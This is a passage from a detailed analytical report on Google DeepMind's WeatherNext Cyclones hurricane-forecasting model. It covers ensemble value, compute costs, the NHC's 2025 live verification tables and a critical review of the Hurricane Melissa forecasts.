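| Always or never prepare | 10,000 or 0 | 0 or 10 | $10 million | 0 |
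| 50 members | 395 | 6 | $6.4 million | 0.36 |
| 1,000 members | 1,000 | 0 | $1 million | 0.90 |
| Perfect forecast | 10 | 0 | $10,000 | 1 |

Both ensembles come from the same model. The smaller one is worth much less only because it misses the 1% chance on about 600 of the 1,000 dangerous occasions.

The study found the same effect with real storms. At a cost/loss ratio of 0.001, a 1,000-member ensemble had more economic value at a lead time of 7 days than a 50-member ensemble had at 5 days. The first manuscript gave a different example of the gain, a value that rose from 0.5 to 0.7 as the ensemble grew from 50 to 1,000 members.

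These two extra days help users with very cheap protection and very large possible losses. If moving the equipment cost $100,000, the company should act only when the forecast chance is above 10%, or 5 members out of 50, which an ensemble of 50 can estimate fairly well. The two days should not be added to the one-day gain in average accuracy, because they come from comparing two sizes of the same ensemble.

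Ensemble size accounts for only part of the model's value. Alet and colleagues compared 56-member ensembles from the weather-only version and GenCast on the probability that a cyclone's centre would pass through a given 1-degree square. The weather-only version had more value at almost all useful cost/loss ratios up to five days ahead. Its advantage was largest at low ratios and long lead times, where a larger ensemble also helps most.

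### Who can run it

A forecast with 1,000 members takes about 20 minutes on 256 TPU v5p chips, including writing the results to disk. The authors supplied this figure after a referee warned that the abstract could mislead readers without access to such hardware.

Each member takes just under a minute on one chip, so 256 chips can compute all 1,000 in four rounds, or about four minutes. Storage probably accounts for much of the rest. At 87 million four-byte values per step and 60 steps, one member takes up about 21 gigabytes and the whole ensemble 21 terabytes, roughly as much as all the weather data used in training. A weather service that kept only the cyclone tracks would need a tiny fraction of this space.

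Four such forecasts a day over a six-month season would take about 2,600 chip-days, more than the 2,240 it took to train the four networks. This is a small job for Google and probably affordable for a large weather service that rents the chips. A service with a single chip would need about 16 hours to produce 1,000 members, which is too long when a new forecast is due every six hours. It could produce the standard 50 in under an hour. Forecasters without these chips can see Google's results on its public website, Weather Lab.

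### The dispute over cyclone formation

The first manuscript claimed that the model "handles tropical cyclogenesis", the formation of new cyclones. A referee objected that researchers don't agree on when a cluster of thunderstorms becomes a cyclone, and that the authors had not tested the claim. The referee asked them to define formation, explain how it is derived from the model's existence map, and measure the model's errors in predicting when and where cyclones form, preferably for each ocean basin.

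The authors removed the claim and explained how the tracker starts a new storm, but declined to run the test. They argued that the economic value scores already cover formation indirectly. Those scores include storms that don't yet exist when the forecast starts, so a model that fails to form a storm, or forms it in the wrong place, puts its wind probabilities in the wrong place. They also said that the record of exactly when and where storms form is particularly noisy.

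The indirect test penalises bad formation forecasts, but it can't isolate their effect on the score. A model that predicts storms will form a day late but then forecasts their tracks very accurately could score the same as one that gets the timing right but forecasts the tracks less accurately. A forecaster watching a disturbance off Africa would want to know which kind of model they were using.

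Noise is a good reason not to score formation to the nearest six hours, but longer periods avoid most of the problem. NHC forecasters estimate the chance that each disturbance will become a cyclone within two days and within seven. Cangialosi and colleagues check these estimates against the best track, counting a storm as formed when it first appears there as a tropical cyclone. For the 2025 Atlantic season, they verified 664 such forecasts and found that the two-day probabilities were generally well calibrated, while the seven-day ones were too low for disturbances given a 10–30% chance. The WeatherNext researchers could have scored their model the same way.

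They told the referee that they expected it to do much better than ENS, which they think forms cyclones too readily. That is plausible, but part of the advantage would come from learning how agencies classify storms, since a storm's record in IBTrACS begins when analysts decide that it qualifies.

NHC forecasters outside the study have asked the developers to make sure future versions of the model don't rely on the NHC's live judgement of whether a cyclone exists. The live tracker starts from the official list of active storms, so once forecasters have declared a cyclone, they can't use the model as an independent check on that decision.

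## The 2025 season at the US National Hurricane Center

WeatherNext Cyclones had its first live season in 2025, when forecasters at the National Hurricane Center (NHC) used it alongside their other guidance. In a live season, the developers can't know the outcome in advance, and a late forecast is of little use.

### The partnership and Weather Lab

Google's engineers worked closely with scientists at the NHC and CIRA while developing the model, according to Michigan Public (2025). Before its public launch, Ferran Alet and Tom Andersson showed it to a group of hurricane experts. One of them had suggested in a paper years earlier that track forecasts might have reached their limits. In Google's *How we’re using AI to help track and predict cyclones*, Andersson recalls this expert calling the model's performance "potentially revolutionary".

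On 12 June 2025 Google opened Weather Lab, a public website with the model's live forecasts. It showed 50 possible outcomes for each storm, up to 15 days ahead, next to forecasts from ECMWF's physics-based models and two earlier Google AI models. Outsiders could also download more than two years of past forecasts to test. Google DeepMind announced the same day that NHC forecasters were already seeing the live forecasts. It described the site as a research tool and referred visitors to their national weather service for warnings.

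The NHC received a new forecast every six hours. *NHC Track and Intensity Models* lists the forecasts under two codes. GDMN is the mean of the 50 ensemble members as Google delivers it, and GDMI is the early version, shifted to match the storm's latest observed position and intensity. Both cover track, intensity and wind radii. Forecasters could also view the whole ensemble in an experimental version of their workstation software.

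In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett calls 2025 a season of experimentation. The centre tested the AI models with its partners before using them for any decisions, then gradually brought them into its forecasts as forecasters gained experience. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) note in *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* that the NHC had never used AI-based models in real-time operations before, and that output from some of them did not always arrive on time. Norcross recalls in *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI* that for most of the season nobody knew how much weight to give Google's forecasts.

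### One forecast cycle

The NHC issues an official forecast for each active storm four times a day. In the 12:00 UTC cycle, for example, the forecaster first estimates the storm's current position, strength and motion. Software then shifts the latest available model runs to match this estimate and averages some of them into consensus forecasts. The forecaster weighs this guidance and predicts the storm's position and maximum wind at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. The forecast goes out at 15:00, and the next cycle begins at 18:00.

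Google's model can produce a forecast in about a minute, but the forecast arrives too late for the cycle in which it starts because the model needs ECMWF's analysis. The 12:00 analysis uses observations made as late as 15:00, when the official forecast is already due. In the 12:00 cycle, forecasters therefore use the 06:00 run in its shifted form, GDMI. The NHC lists runs of ECMWF's own single forecast only at 00:00 and 12:00, so in half of the cycles the newest usable run is 12 hours old.

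The forecaster's judgement matters most when forecast models disagree. In late September 2025, Hurricane Humberto was so close to the developing storm Imelda that the two could affect each other's paths, and the long-range forecasts for Imelda fell into two groups. Averaging such forecasts can give a path between the groups that is unlikely according to every model. To get more observations into the models, the NHC sent a research jet around both systems on the same flight for the first time, according to Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*. The official forecasts never predicted a US landfall, although the early ones brought Imelda closer to the coast than it came.

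Forecasters also try not to change their forecast more than necessary, because people need a stable basis for planning. Cangialosi and colleagues found that in 2023–2025 the official track forecasts for four and five days ahead changed less from one forecast cycle to the next than those of the main global models. The comparison did not include Google's model.

The forecasters could see GDMI, so the official forecast was not independent of it. Some of the official forecast's accuracy in 2025 may have come from GDMI, but how much is unknown because nobody ran a parallel set of official forecasts without it.

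### Which version ran when

The forecasts in the NHC's archive come from a system that changed during the season:

| Time in 2025 | What ran or changed |
| --- | --- |
| From June | WeatherNext Cyclones with the first tracker |
| From 25 September | WeatherNext Cyclones with the upgraded tracker |
| October | Google puts WeatherNext 2, a later update of the model, into operation |

Google DeepMind writes that WeatherNext Cyclones "ran during the hurricane season" and that WeatherNext 2 became operational in October. It does not say whether the NHC's forecasts switched to WeatherNext 2 then, so there is some doubt about which network produced the forecasts for the last storms of the season, including Melissa.

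The tracker upgrade hardly changed the tracks but improved the intensity and size values. The live track results should therefore be a fair test of the published system, but the live intensity results probably understate its accuracy.

### Track errors

The NHC's verification compares all models on the same forecasts. It leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern North Pacific, because GDMI was not yet available. One of the omitted Pacific storms was Erick, which struck Mexico on 19 June after intensifying much faster than the NHC had predicted.

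These are the average track errors in the Atlantic, converted from nautical miles to kilometres:

| Forecast | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | 5 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind (GDMI) | 49 | 77 | 123 | 207 | 321 |
| NHC official forecast | 58 | 91 | 151 | 211 | 312 |
| ECMWF single forecast | 70 | 121 | 190 | 234 | 323 |
| US global model (GFS) | 85 | 146 | 238 | 410 | 671 |
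| US global ensemble mean | 74 | 127 | 186 | 271 | 356 |
| HAFS-A | 84 | 133 | 198 | 269 | 334 |
| Simple consensus (TVCN) | 67 | 111 | 183 | 259 | 351 |
| Corrected consensus (HCCA) | 58 | 97 | 162 | 219 | 301 |
| Number of forecasts | 170 | 135 | 103 | 78 | 59 |

TVCN is a plain average of several models. HCCA gives its members different weights according to their past performance and corrects their usual biases.

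In the eastern North Pacific, the errors were:

| Forecast | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | 5 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind (GDMI) | 51 | 72 | 84 | 105 | 162 |
| NHC official forecast | 51 | 76 | 97 | 144 | 207 |
| ECMWF single forecast | 65 | 100 | 131 | 185 | 252 |
| US global model (GFS) | 56 | 101 | 145 | 220 | 295 |
| US global ensemble mean | 57 | 95 | 143 | 223 | 306 |
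| HAFS-A | 61 | 106 | 158 | 221 | 302 |
| Simple consensus (TVCN) | 50 | 83 | 120 | 169 | 238 |
| Corrected consensus (HCCA) | 49 | 80 | 106 | 151 | 225 |
| Number of forecasts | 157 | 116 | 87 | 66 | 49 |

In the Atlantic, Google's three-day track forecasts had an error of 123 km, about the same as the 121 km error of ECMWF's two-day forecasts. The one-day gain found in the study therefore also appeared in live use at that lead time. However, the NHC's tables contain ECMWF's single forecast, while the study used the mean of ENS, so they don't directly test the study's main claim about tracks.

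This comparison favours Google's model because its forecast is an ensemble mean and ECMWF's was on average about three hours older. The US global ensemble mean also benefits from averaging and is run as often as Google's model. The US mean's two-day error in the Atlantic was 127 km, so Google's model was about a day ahead of it too.

The Atlantic result was much weaker at five days. Google's model was only 3 km more accurate than ECMWF's single forecast, and less accurate than both the official forecast and HCCA. Its advantage over ECMWF's forecast was 90 km in the Pacific and 42 km across both basins, weighted by the number of forecasts. Google DeepMind had reported an average advantage of 140 km over ENS on the storms of 2023 and 2024. In those years ECMWF's single forecast had larger five-day errors than ENS and so should have been easier to improve on. Switching the comparison from ENS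 to the single forecast therefore doesn't explain the smaller advantage.

Chance might explain the five-day result in the Atlantic, since the 59 forecasts come from a few long-lived storms. The NHC's report includes no significance tests for these differences. The strong Pacific results call for the same caution, since the five-day figures there come from 49 forecasts.

Melissa contributed to the US global model's very large errors, raising them by roughly 20–30% at long lead times, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Even without that storm, the model's five-day error in the Atlantic would have been above 500 km.

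Cangialosi and colleagues write that Google's model "slightly outperformed" the official forecast in the Atlantic up to three days ahead, though its errors were 15–18% smaller at one to three days. In the Pacific, its errors were 27% smaller at four days and 22% smaller at five than those of the official forecasts, which themselves set accuracy records that season at one to five days. The records were not due entirely to better guidance, because the Pacific storms were somewhat easier to forecast than usual.

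At most lead times in 2025, the NHC's official track forecasts were no longer more accurate on average than every individual model. The NHC has long told the public that its official forecasts beat any individual model on average, and it still said so on its page on models in June 2026. Hogsett makes the same point in his interview.

Like Google's model, ECMWF's AI model had smaller track errors than the official forecast across the two basins, according to a chart by James Franklin and Mark DeMaria that Local 10 published. The ECMWF model's intensity forecasts had no skill.

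Hogsett and Franklin, a retired NHC branch chief, are co-authors of the *Nature* paper, as are Cangialosi, Martinez and DeMaria. The verification report's other two authors, Brad Reinhart and Philippe Papin, did not co-author the paper. The NHC's scoring rules are older than the model, and the errors are calculated from archived forecasts, so there is little room for favouritism in the numbers themselves.

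### Intensity errors

The average intensity errors in the Atlantic, in knots, were:

| Forecast | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | 5 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind (GDMI) | 9.4 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 17.3 | 21.9 |
| NHC official forecast | 9.3 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 17.2 | 20.4 |
| HAFS-A | 10.7 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 20.6 | 21.8 |
| HAFS-B | 10.3 | 15.6 | 17.5 | 21.2 | 20.9 |
| US global model (GFS) | 12.8 | 20.2 | 25.8 | 30.5 | 32.2 |
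| ECMWF single forecast | 14.8 | 24.3 | 29.6 | 32.2 | 35.3 |
| Simple consensus (IVCN) | 9.6 | 15.0 | 17.5 | 20.2 | 21.2 |
| No-skill baseline | 13.7 | 22.9 | 31.0 | 35.0 | 37.3 |

And in the eastern North Pacific:

| Forecast | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | 5 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind (GDMI) | 8.6 | 11.5 | 12.9 | 15.9 | 16.7 |
| NHC official forecast | 7.9 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 14.5 | 14.2 |
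| HAFS-A | 10.6 | 12.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 12.0 |
| HAFS-B | 9.7 | 12.4 | 12.0 | 14.8 | 15.7 |
| US global model (GFS) | 11.4 | 15.3 | 17.1 | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| ECMWF single forecast | 12.6 | 18.6 | 20.3 | 24.9 | 26.0 |
| Simple consensus (IVCN) | 8.6 | 11.5 | 12.0 | 15.2 | 14.3 |
| No-skill baseline | 11.7 | 16.8 | 19.3 | 22.8 | 24.3 |

The baseline is a simple statistical forecast that uses a storm's recent behaviour and the record of past storms, but no information about the current atmosphere. It shows how hard the storms were to predict. The NHC defines skill as the percentage by which a forecast improves on it:

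skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

At three days, Google's model had a skill of 53% in the Atlantic (100 × (31.0 − 14.6) / 31.0) and 33% in the Pacific. Its errors were still larger in the Atlantic, because the storms there were much harder to predict. Three of the season's five Atlantic hurricanes reached Category 5.

Google's model compared well with HAFS-A, the study's main standard for intensity, up to three days. In the Atlantic, its three-day error was smaller than HAFS-A's two-day error. Its error there was still 3.3 knots smaller than HAFS-A's at four days, but the two were level at five. In the Pacific, HAFS-A's error was smaller by 2.8 knots at four days and 4.7 at five, and HAFS-B beat Google's model from two and a half days onwards. Across both basins, the five-day errors averaged 19.5 knots for Google's model and 17.4 for HAFS-A.

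In the tests on 2023 and 2024, by contrast, the model had smaller intensity errors than every physics-based competitor at almost every lead time. The first tracker may be partly responsible for the difference. About 70% of the Atlantic season's activity came after 10 September, so many Atlantic forecasts used the upgraded version. This could also help explain why the model compared better in the Atlantic than in the Pacific. The NHC did not score the forecasts before and after the upgrade separately.

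The official intensity forecast was harder to beat. In the Atlantic, Google's model did better than it from 36 to 60 hours and tied with it at 72 hours, but did worse at the other four lead times. In the Pacific, the official forecast did better at every lead time. Local 10 therefore overstated the result when it said the model beat the official forecast at most lead times in the Atlantic.

Early reports were also too favourable. In November 2025, Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reported a preliminary analysis by Franklin that ranked the model first for both track and intensity in both basins. In the final figures, it was the best individual model for Pacific intensity only up to two days ahead, and CIRA's *New Publication* (2026) describes its skill there as comparable to that of the simple consensus. Hogsett was more careful at the time, calling the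 model "one of the top-performing individual models" in an interview carried by KION, a Californian broadcaster. He also advised judging models over whole seasons.

DeMaria also used the Brier skill score to evaluate the ensemble's probabilities of rapid intensification. This score averages the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and compares that average with a baseline's. According to Local 10, Google's ensemble was the best of the models tested two to three days ahead but performed poorly at short lead times. The Nature study scored rapid intensification only in the first 24 hours, so it left out the lead times at which the live ensemble was strongest. The tracker upgrade may have affected these results too.

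### The study's own results for 2025

The authors added an evaluation of the 2025 season during peer review to strengthen the case that the model works in practice. They kept it out of the main text because the storm records were still provisional. The NHC's scoring method requires knowing whether a system was a tropical cyclone at each moment, which agencies outside the two American basins had not yet settled. The US intensity and size values for other oceans were also unfinished and less reliable.

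The evaluation covers only the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. It scores the ensemble mean but not the forecast probabilities, so it can't show whether the ensemble was well calibrated in 2025 or how useful it was for rare events. It also leaves out the western North Pacific and the Indian Ocean, where many countries have no equivalent of HAFS and a good global intensity forecast could be especially valuable.

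The authors scored both the tracker that ran live until September and its replacement. This helps to separate the network's skill from that of the surrounding software, but forecasters did not have the replacement's better values for most of the season. In Google DeepMind's charts, the model's three-day intensity error was about 11 knots in each year from 2023 to 2025, whereas the live forecasts in the NHC's tables had an average error of 13.8 knots across the two basins. The earlier tracker may explain part of this gap, but the samples and the treatment of late forecasts may also differ.

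The NHC's verification, which uses storm records from February 2026, is stronger evidence about what forecasters received, but it does not score the wind radii from Google's model.

### The consensus experiment

Forecasters rarely rely on one model, so the study also tested whether WeatherNext Cyclones would improve the NHC's consensus forecasts. The researchers added its ensemble mean, as a single member, to TVCN for track and IVCN for intensity. One referee said this greatly improved the skill of both. For intensity, the combination beat the existing consensus at lead times up to five days. The first manuscript gave six days, which the researchers corrected after the referee pointed out the error.

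TVCN and IVCN are plain averages, but the authors used a weighted average. Another referee asked what they had optimised, on which data, and whether the weights varied with lead time or ocean basin. The authors replied that they had added these details to the paper. The choice of data matters because weights fitted to the storms used for scoring will score better than they would in a new season.

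The benefit of adding a model depends on its weight, its accuracy and how similar its errors are to those of the existing consensus. If the model's typical error is a, the consensus's is b, and the correlation between their errors is r, then giving the model a weight w produces a typical error e:

e² = w²a² + (1 − w)²b² + 2w(1 − w)rab

The last term grows with the correlation, so two forecasts that go wrong in the same way gain little from averaging. The three-day Atlantic track errors of 2025 give a rough idea of the sizes involved. They were 123 km for Google's model and 183 km for TVCN. The correlation is unknown, so the table tries two values:

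| Weight on Google's model | Error if r = 0.3 (km) | Error if r = 0.6 (km) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 183 | 183 |
| One sixth | 160 | 166 |
| One half | 125 | 138 |
| Best possible | 115 (weight 76%) | 123 (weight 92%) |

Adding Google's model improves the consensus in every case. But when the model has a weight of one sixth, the consensus is still far less accurate than the model alone. The consensus clearly beats the model only when the model has a heavy weight and its errors are fairly independent of the other models' errors.

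Hogsett says that AI and physics-based models make different types of errors, which is a reason to combine them. The errors are not fully independent, though, because Google's model was trained on ECMWF's analyses and starts every forecast from them. If the analysis puts a weak storm in the wrong place, both Google's forecast and ECMWF's will start from the wrong position.

After the season, scientists at the NHC and CIRA began rebuilding the consensus forecasts to include Google's model. By 1 June 2026 it was one of six possible members of TVCN and one of eight in IVCN, with the same weight as the others. It was also part of the consensus for wind radii. Equal weighting sacrifices some accuracy if the model repeats its 2025 performance, but it keeps forecasters from relying too heavily on one season's results. Google's model was not yet listed as an input to HCCA, which weights its members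 by past performance.

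## The forecast of Hurricane Melissa in October 2025

Melissa was the last storm of the 2025 Atlantic season and by far its most destructive. It is also Google's main example of how its model can help people in danger. Readers can check that example against the short discussions that the NHC publishes with every official forecast. In each discussion, the forecaster explains the reasoning behind the forecast and often names the models used. The discussions for Melissa describe what Google's ensemble showed from day to day, and the forecasters wrote them before they knew the outcome.

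Since the ensemble may have come from WeatherNext 2, Melissa tests Google's live system, but not necessarily the exact model in the *Nature* study.

### A week from formation to landfall

The NHC completed its final report on Melissa in February 2026. According to The Watchers' summary, *Post-season NHC report finds Melissa tied for strongest Atlantic hurricane* (2026), the storm formed at 06:00 UTC on 21 October, about 510 km south of Port-au-Prince, Haiti. It developed from a disturbance that had left the African coast eight days earlier.

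For four days Melissa moved slowly across the central Caribbean with winds of 40–60 knots. Wind shear, a change in wind with height, tilted the storm, so its centre at the surface did not line up with its centre several kilometres up. On 25 October the shear weakened and the storm straightened. It then intensified rapidly over water at 30–31 °C, with its winds increasing by 105 knots in 72 hours, according to Reinhart.

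Melissa's winds peaked at 165 knots, tying the Atlantic record, with a central pressure of 892 hPa. It struck south-western Jamaica near New Hope at 17:25 UTC on 28 October, with winds of 160 knots. No Atlantic hurricane on record has come ashore with stronger winds. In its *Hurricane Melissa Tropical Cyclone Update* (2025), the NHC estimated the landfall pressure at 892 hPa. The final report raised that estimate to 897 hPa, according to ljmac75 and cycloneye (2026), who quote it in *NATL*, a storm forum thread.

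The table covers eight official forecasts. Times are US Eastern Daylight Time, four hours behind UTC. The winds are the NHC's estimates at the time, and the pressures are the values reported closest in time, up to 12 hours earlier or later.

| Forecast | Hours to landfall | Wind (knots) | Pressure (hPa) | Highest wind in official forecast (knots) | Google's ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
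| 21 Oct, 11 am | 170 | 45 | 1,003 | 70 | Most members stay in the Caribbean |
| 22 Oct, 11 am | 146 | 45 | 1,000 | 105 | Mean turns north-east; many members hit Hispaniola |
| 23 Oct, 5 pm | 116 | 40 | 1,001 | 125 | Mean shifts south-west; all 50 reach Category 3 or higher |
| 24 Oct, 11 am | 98 | 40 | 995 | 130 | All 50 reach Category 4 or 5 |
| 25 Oct, 11 am | 74 | 60 | 993 | 135 | About 40 of 50 reach Category 5 |
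| 25 Oct, 5 pm | 68 | 80 | 967 | 140 | About 40 of 50 reach Category 5 |
| 26 Oct, 11 am | 50 | 120 | 953 | 140 | Members differ widely on timing after Jamaica |
| 27 Oct, 11 am | 26 | 145 | 908 | 145 | Mean is part of the blend for the official track |

### Where the storm would go

In the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 1* (2025), John Cangialosi and Lisa Bucci expected "slow and steady" strengthening to 70 knots after five days. Melissa had winds of about 120 knots by then. The two forecasters drew the track between Google's ensemble mean and HCCA, the corrected consensus, so Google's model influenced the official forecast from the start.

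Cangialosi explained in *Discussion Number 2* that the track forecast was uncertain because it depended on how the storm's structure developed. If Melissa became upright and well organised, it could turn north-east through a gap in the high pressure and cross Hispaniola, the island that Haiti and the Dominican Republic share. If it stayed lopsided, it would probably stall and then drift west. The US global model (GFS) predicted the north-east turn, but most members of the GFS, ECMWF and Google ensembles predicted that the storm would stay in the Caribbean.

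A day later, Google's mean turned north-east too. Philippe Papin noted in *Discussion Number 5* that "a significant fraction" of its ensemble members took the storm into Hispaniola. ECMWF's single forecast and ensemble mean moved the storm more slowly to the north-north-west. Papin mostly followed them, but placed the official track slightly east of the ECMWF mean "out of respect of the reliable GDMI aid". Melissa went further west than the official track, so this adjustment towards Google's model was in the wrong direction.

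On the same day, the insurance broker BMS (2025) mapped the ensemble members' tracks and saw the storm stalling, with a high probability that it would then pass over Jamaica, Cuba and the southern Bahamas. Neither BMS nor Papin gave the share of members that struck Jamaica.

By the afternoon of 23 October, Google's mean had "abruptly shifted" from the north-east side of the range of tracks to the south-west side, close to ECMWF's forecast, Papin wrote in *Discussion Number 10*. Both versions of HAFS moved the other way. That night, Jack Beven's *Discussion Number 11* described two groups of forecasts. In the GFS and HAFS forecasts, Melissa passed east of Jamaica. In Google's mean, it passed south of the island and then went north near its western end, which is roughly what happened. The HCCA consensus and the physics-based ECMWF, British and Canadian models also had this track.

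In *Discussion Number 13* the next morning, Papin based the forecast track roughly on a blend of HCCA and Google's mean. According to Reinhart, the track's four-day position was off by 11 nautical miles (20 km). The average official error at four days that season was 211 km.

This precision was partly luck. The forecast issued a day later, at 11 am on 25 October, placed the storm's 8 am position on the 28th about 125 km east-north-east of the earlier prediction and already inland, so it must have missed by more than 100 km. Over the whole storm, the average five-day official error was still about half the average for 2020–2024. Reinhart found that Google's mean was as accurate as the official track or slightly better, and considerably more accurate than any other individual model.

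Google's model most clearly added to the track forecast on 25 October. In *Discussion Number 17*, Papin wrote that Google's mean and ECMWF's AI model forecast Melissa to move west, or even west-south-west, over the next day or so. ECMWF's physics-based model and HAFS forecast a west-north-west drift towards Jamaica. The following morning, Robbie Berg reported in *Discussion Number 20* that the centre had moved west-south-west over the past 12 hours. The more southerly path also affected the storm's strength, because it gave Melissa more time over warm water before it met Jamaica's mountains.

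In their ECMWF review, *Hurricane Melissa*, Magnusson and Prates describe larger track errors in the centre's ensembles. Forecasts from 20–22 October had the storm turning north too early and too far east, in both ENS and the ensemble version of AIFS, ECMWF's AI model. Forecasts from around 25 October still had it turning early and threatening eastern Jamaica. Both ensembles had a large spread, which at least showed that the track was uncertain.

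Timing remained difficult for every model. On 25 October, the members of Google's ensemble forecast positions four days ahead that ranged from inland Jamaica to the Atlantic north-east of Cuba. That afternoon's official track, again a blend of HCCA and Google's mean, had the centre north of Jamaica by 18:00 UTC on the 28th. The storm had come ashore on the island's southern side only half an hour before that time. Because the official track was a blend, we can't tell from it how much of this error came from Google's model.

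### How strong it would become

Melissa still looked weak on the afternoon of 23 October, with winds of 40 knots and a broad, tilted circulation. In the official forecast, Papin nevertheless predicted winds of 115 knots in three days and 125 knots in four. Three days later the winds were near 120 knots.

All 50 members of Google's ensemble predicted that Melissa would reach at least Category 3, and Papin wrote that his forecast was "in best agreement" with their mean. Some regional hurricane models predicted an even stronger storm. The next morning, every Google member predicted Category 4 or higher, and the members differed mainly on when the rapid intensification would begin.

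By 11 am on 25 October, "roughly 40/50" members reached Category 5, as they had in previous cycles. Papin said he was "not ready to forecast that intensity yet given the track uncertainty." His forecast peaked at 135 knots, just below the Category 5 threshold of 137.

Six hours later, in *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 18*, he raised the peak to 140 knots. The share of Google's members reaching Category 5 was still four fifths, so a change in the ensemble cannot explain the decision. Several other things had changed:

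- Melissa's estimated winds had risen from 60 to 80 knots.
- A satellite image showed a ring around the centre of a kind that often precedes rapid intensification.
- The models' tracks had moved closer together, and the GFS now also predicted a direct hit on Jamaica.
- The latest HAFS-A run reached Category 5 within 48 hours.

Google's ensemble consistently pointed to a very strong storm, and the new evidence seems to have persuaded the forecaster, Papin, to act on that guidance. He listed both Google's ensemble mean and HAFS-A among the guidance he favored.

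According to Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center* (2026), this was the first time the NHC had forecast that a storm would strengthen from Category 1 to Category 5. The starting wind of 80 knots is in Category 1. The NHC normally changes its forecasts more gradually. On 22 October, for example, Papin kept his intensity forecast below HCCA and the regional models to avoid departing too far from the previous forecast. Local 10 called the later forecasts "uncharacteristically aggressive" and wrote that Google's model had given forecasters extra confidence to issue them.

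Google's forecasts were still too low. The one made five days ahead was for winds of 125 knots at about the time of landfall, 35 knots less than the actual speed. When the official forecast had a peak of 135 knots, Papin described it as closest to Google's mean, so the mean was probably around 30 knots below Melissa's eventual peak.

Averaging may explain some of that shortfall. If half the members reach 160 knots on Monday and 130 knots on Tuesday, and the other half do the reverse, every member peaks at 160 knots but the mean is 145 knots on both days. Averaging does not affect the share of members reaching Category 5, which was the more useful signal in this case.

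### What else went into the forecast

HAFS also predicted an extreme hurricane, at times stronger than Google's mean predicted. Lowry (2025) reported in *Melissa Forecast to Rapidly Strengthen into a Major Hurricane this Weekend* that an official forecast from before the intensification was more aggressive than Google's mean and HCCA, but less aggressive than the "very bullish" HAFS. By 25 October, the two versions of HAFS had been predicting a peak around Category 5 "on and off" for several days. In *Discussion Number 21*, on 26 October, both versions predicted that Melissa would reach Category 5 shortly before landfall.

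HAFS predicted Category 5 "on and off", so forecasters couldn't easily tell from its runs how likely that outcome was. HAFS had also forecast a track east of Jamaica on the 23rd, which made its intensity forecasts harder to trust. Google's ensemble seems to have helped by giving Category 5 a high probability in one cycle after another, with a track that was mostly better.

ECMWF's systems were less useful for predicting the storm's intensity. Magnusson and Prates report that some ENS members predicted the rapid intensification in forecasts from 23–25 October, though none predicted a central pressure below 900 hPa. The AIFS ensemble missed the rapid intensification entirely. AIFS and Google's model are both AI models that start from ECMWF's analysis, so the use of AI alone does not explain Google's success. The difference in their forecasts is consistent with the argument that training on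 storm records helps, but the two models differ in other ways too.

Once Melissa had intensified, ECMWF's analyses put its central pressure around 60 hPa too high, so Google's later forecasts started from data showing a much weaker hurricane. The usual adjustment to the storm's observed intensity corrected this error at the start of each forecast, but it could not give the network accurate data on the storm's core.

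Aircraft supplied much of what forecasters knew about the storm. On 22 October, an Air Force crew found that the centre had re-formed further north-east, and *Discussion Number 4* calls their data "extremely useful". On the night of the 24th, radar on a NOAA aircraft showed that the centre about 5.5 km up was still 20–25 nautical miles from the surface centre. Beven concluded in *Discussion Number 15* that rapid intensification might be another 6–12 hours away. By the next morning, the radar showed that the two centres were much more closely aligned, and by that afternoon rapid intensification had probably begun.

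The latest intensity guidance that night predicted a weaker storm than before, mainly because several models now took Melissa near or over Jamaica sooner. Beven's own track kept it offshore for at least three days, so he left the forecast peak at 135 knots. Such judgements may help explain why, according to Reinhart, the official forecasts for Melissa had smaller intensity errors than all the guidance up to four days ahead.

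Google's ensemble mean matched or slightly beat the forecasters on track, but the forecasters were more accurate on intensity, which Google's account emphasises. This weakens the claim that the model was decisive in forecasting Melissa's strength. The forecasters may have done better partly because Google's ensemble encouraged them to predict a stronger storm, but the size of its contribution is unknown.

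A single storm is also weak evidence of whether the model's probabilities are right. If one model gives a hurricane an 80% chance of reaching Category 5 and another gives it 40%, a Category 5 outcome favours the first model by only two to one. Repeated forecasts of 80% add little, because they all concern the same storm. Judging the model also requires the cases in which most ensemble members reached Category 5 and the storm didn't, and people are much less likely to write articles about those. Scores for rapid intensification over many storms are a better guide.

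### Google's account and the NHC's

In its May 2026 article, Google DeepMind writes that the model predicted a Category 5 landfall in Jamaica "five days in advance with 80% confidence", and that this confidence rose to nearly 100% three days in advance. The NHC's discussions broadly support the account of an early and confident warning, but not these figures.

Five days before landfall, Papin reported that all 50 members reached at least Category 3, but he gave no count for Category 5. Three days before landfall, he twice reported that about 80% reached Category 5. That figure included members that peaked over the open sea, so no more than about 80% could have struck Jamaica at Category 5. Google may have used different runs or a different way of counting, but the article does not explain how Google calculated its percentages.

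The article also contrasts the model with "traditional models" whose forecasts shifted between Haiti and Jamaica. Google's mean forecast also shifted, towards Hispaniola on 22 October and back a day later. Elsewhere the article is more balanced, crediting HAFS, satellites and aircraft as well as WeatherNext.

In the NHC's later account, Reinhart also slightly overstates the centre's own forecast, writing that it gave nearly three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall. The forecast from the afternoon of 25 October predicted Category 5 winds over the sea, then weakening to 130 knots as the storm neared Jamaica. In its 5 am and 11 am discussions on the 26th, the centre expected Melissa to arrive as a Category 4 hurricane.

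Forecasters thought that a new eyewall might form around the old one, a process that usually weakens a hurricane for a time. In *Discussion Number 25*, issued 26 hours before landfall, Beven forecast winds of 140 knots close to the coast. The NHC gave nearly three days' notice of a Category 5 hurricane near Jamaica.

### The warning and the toll

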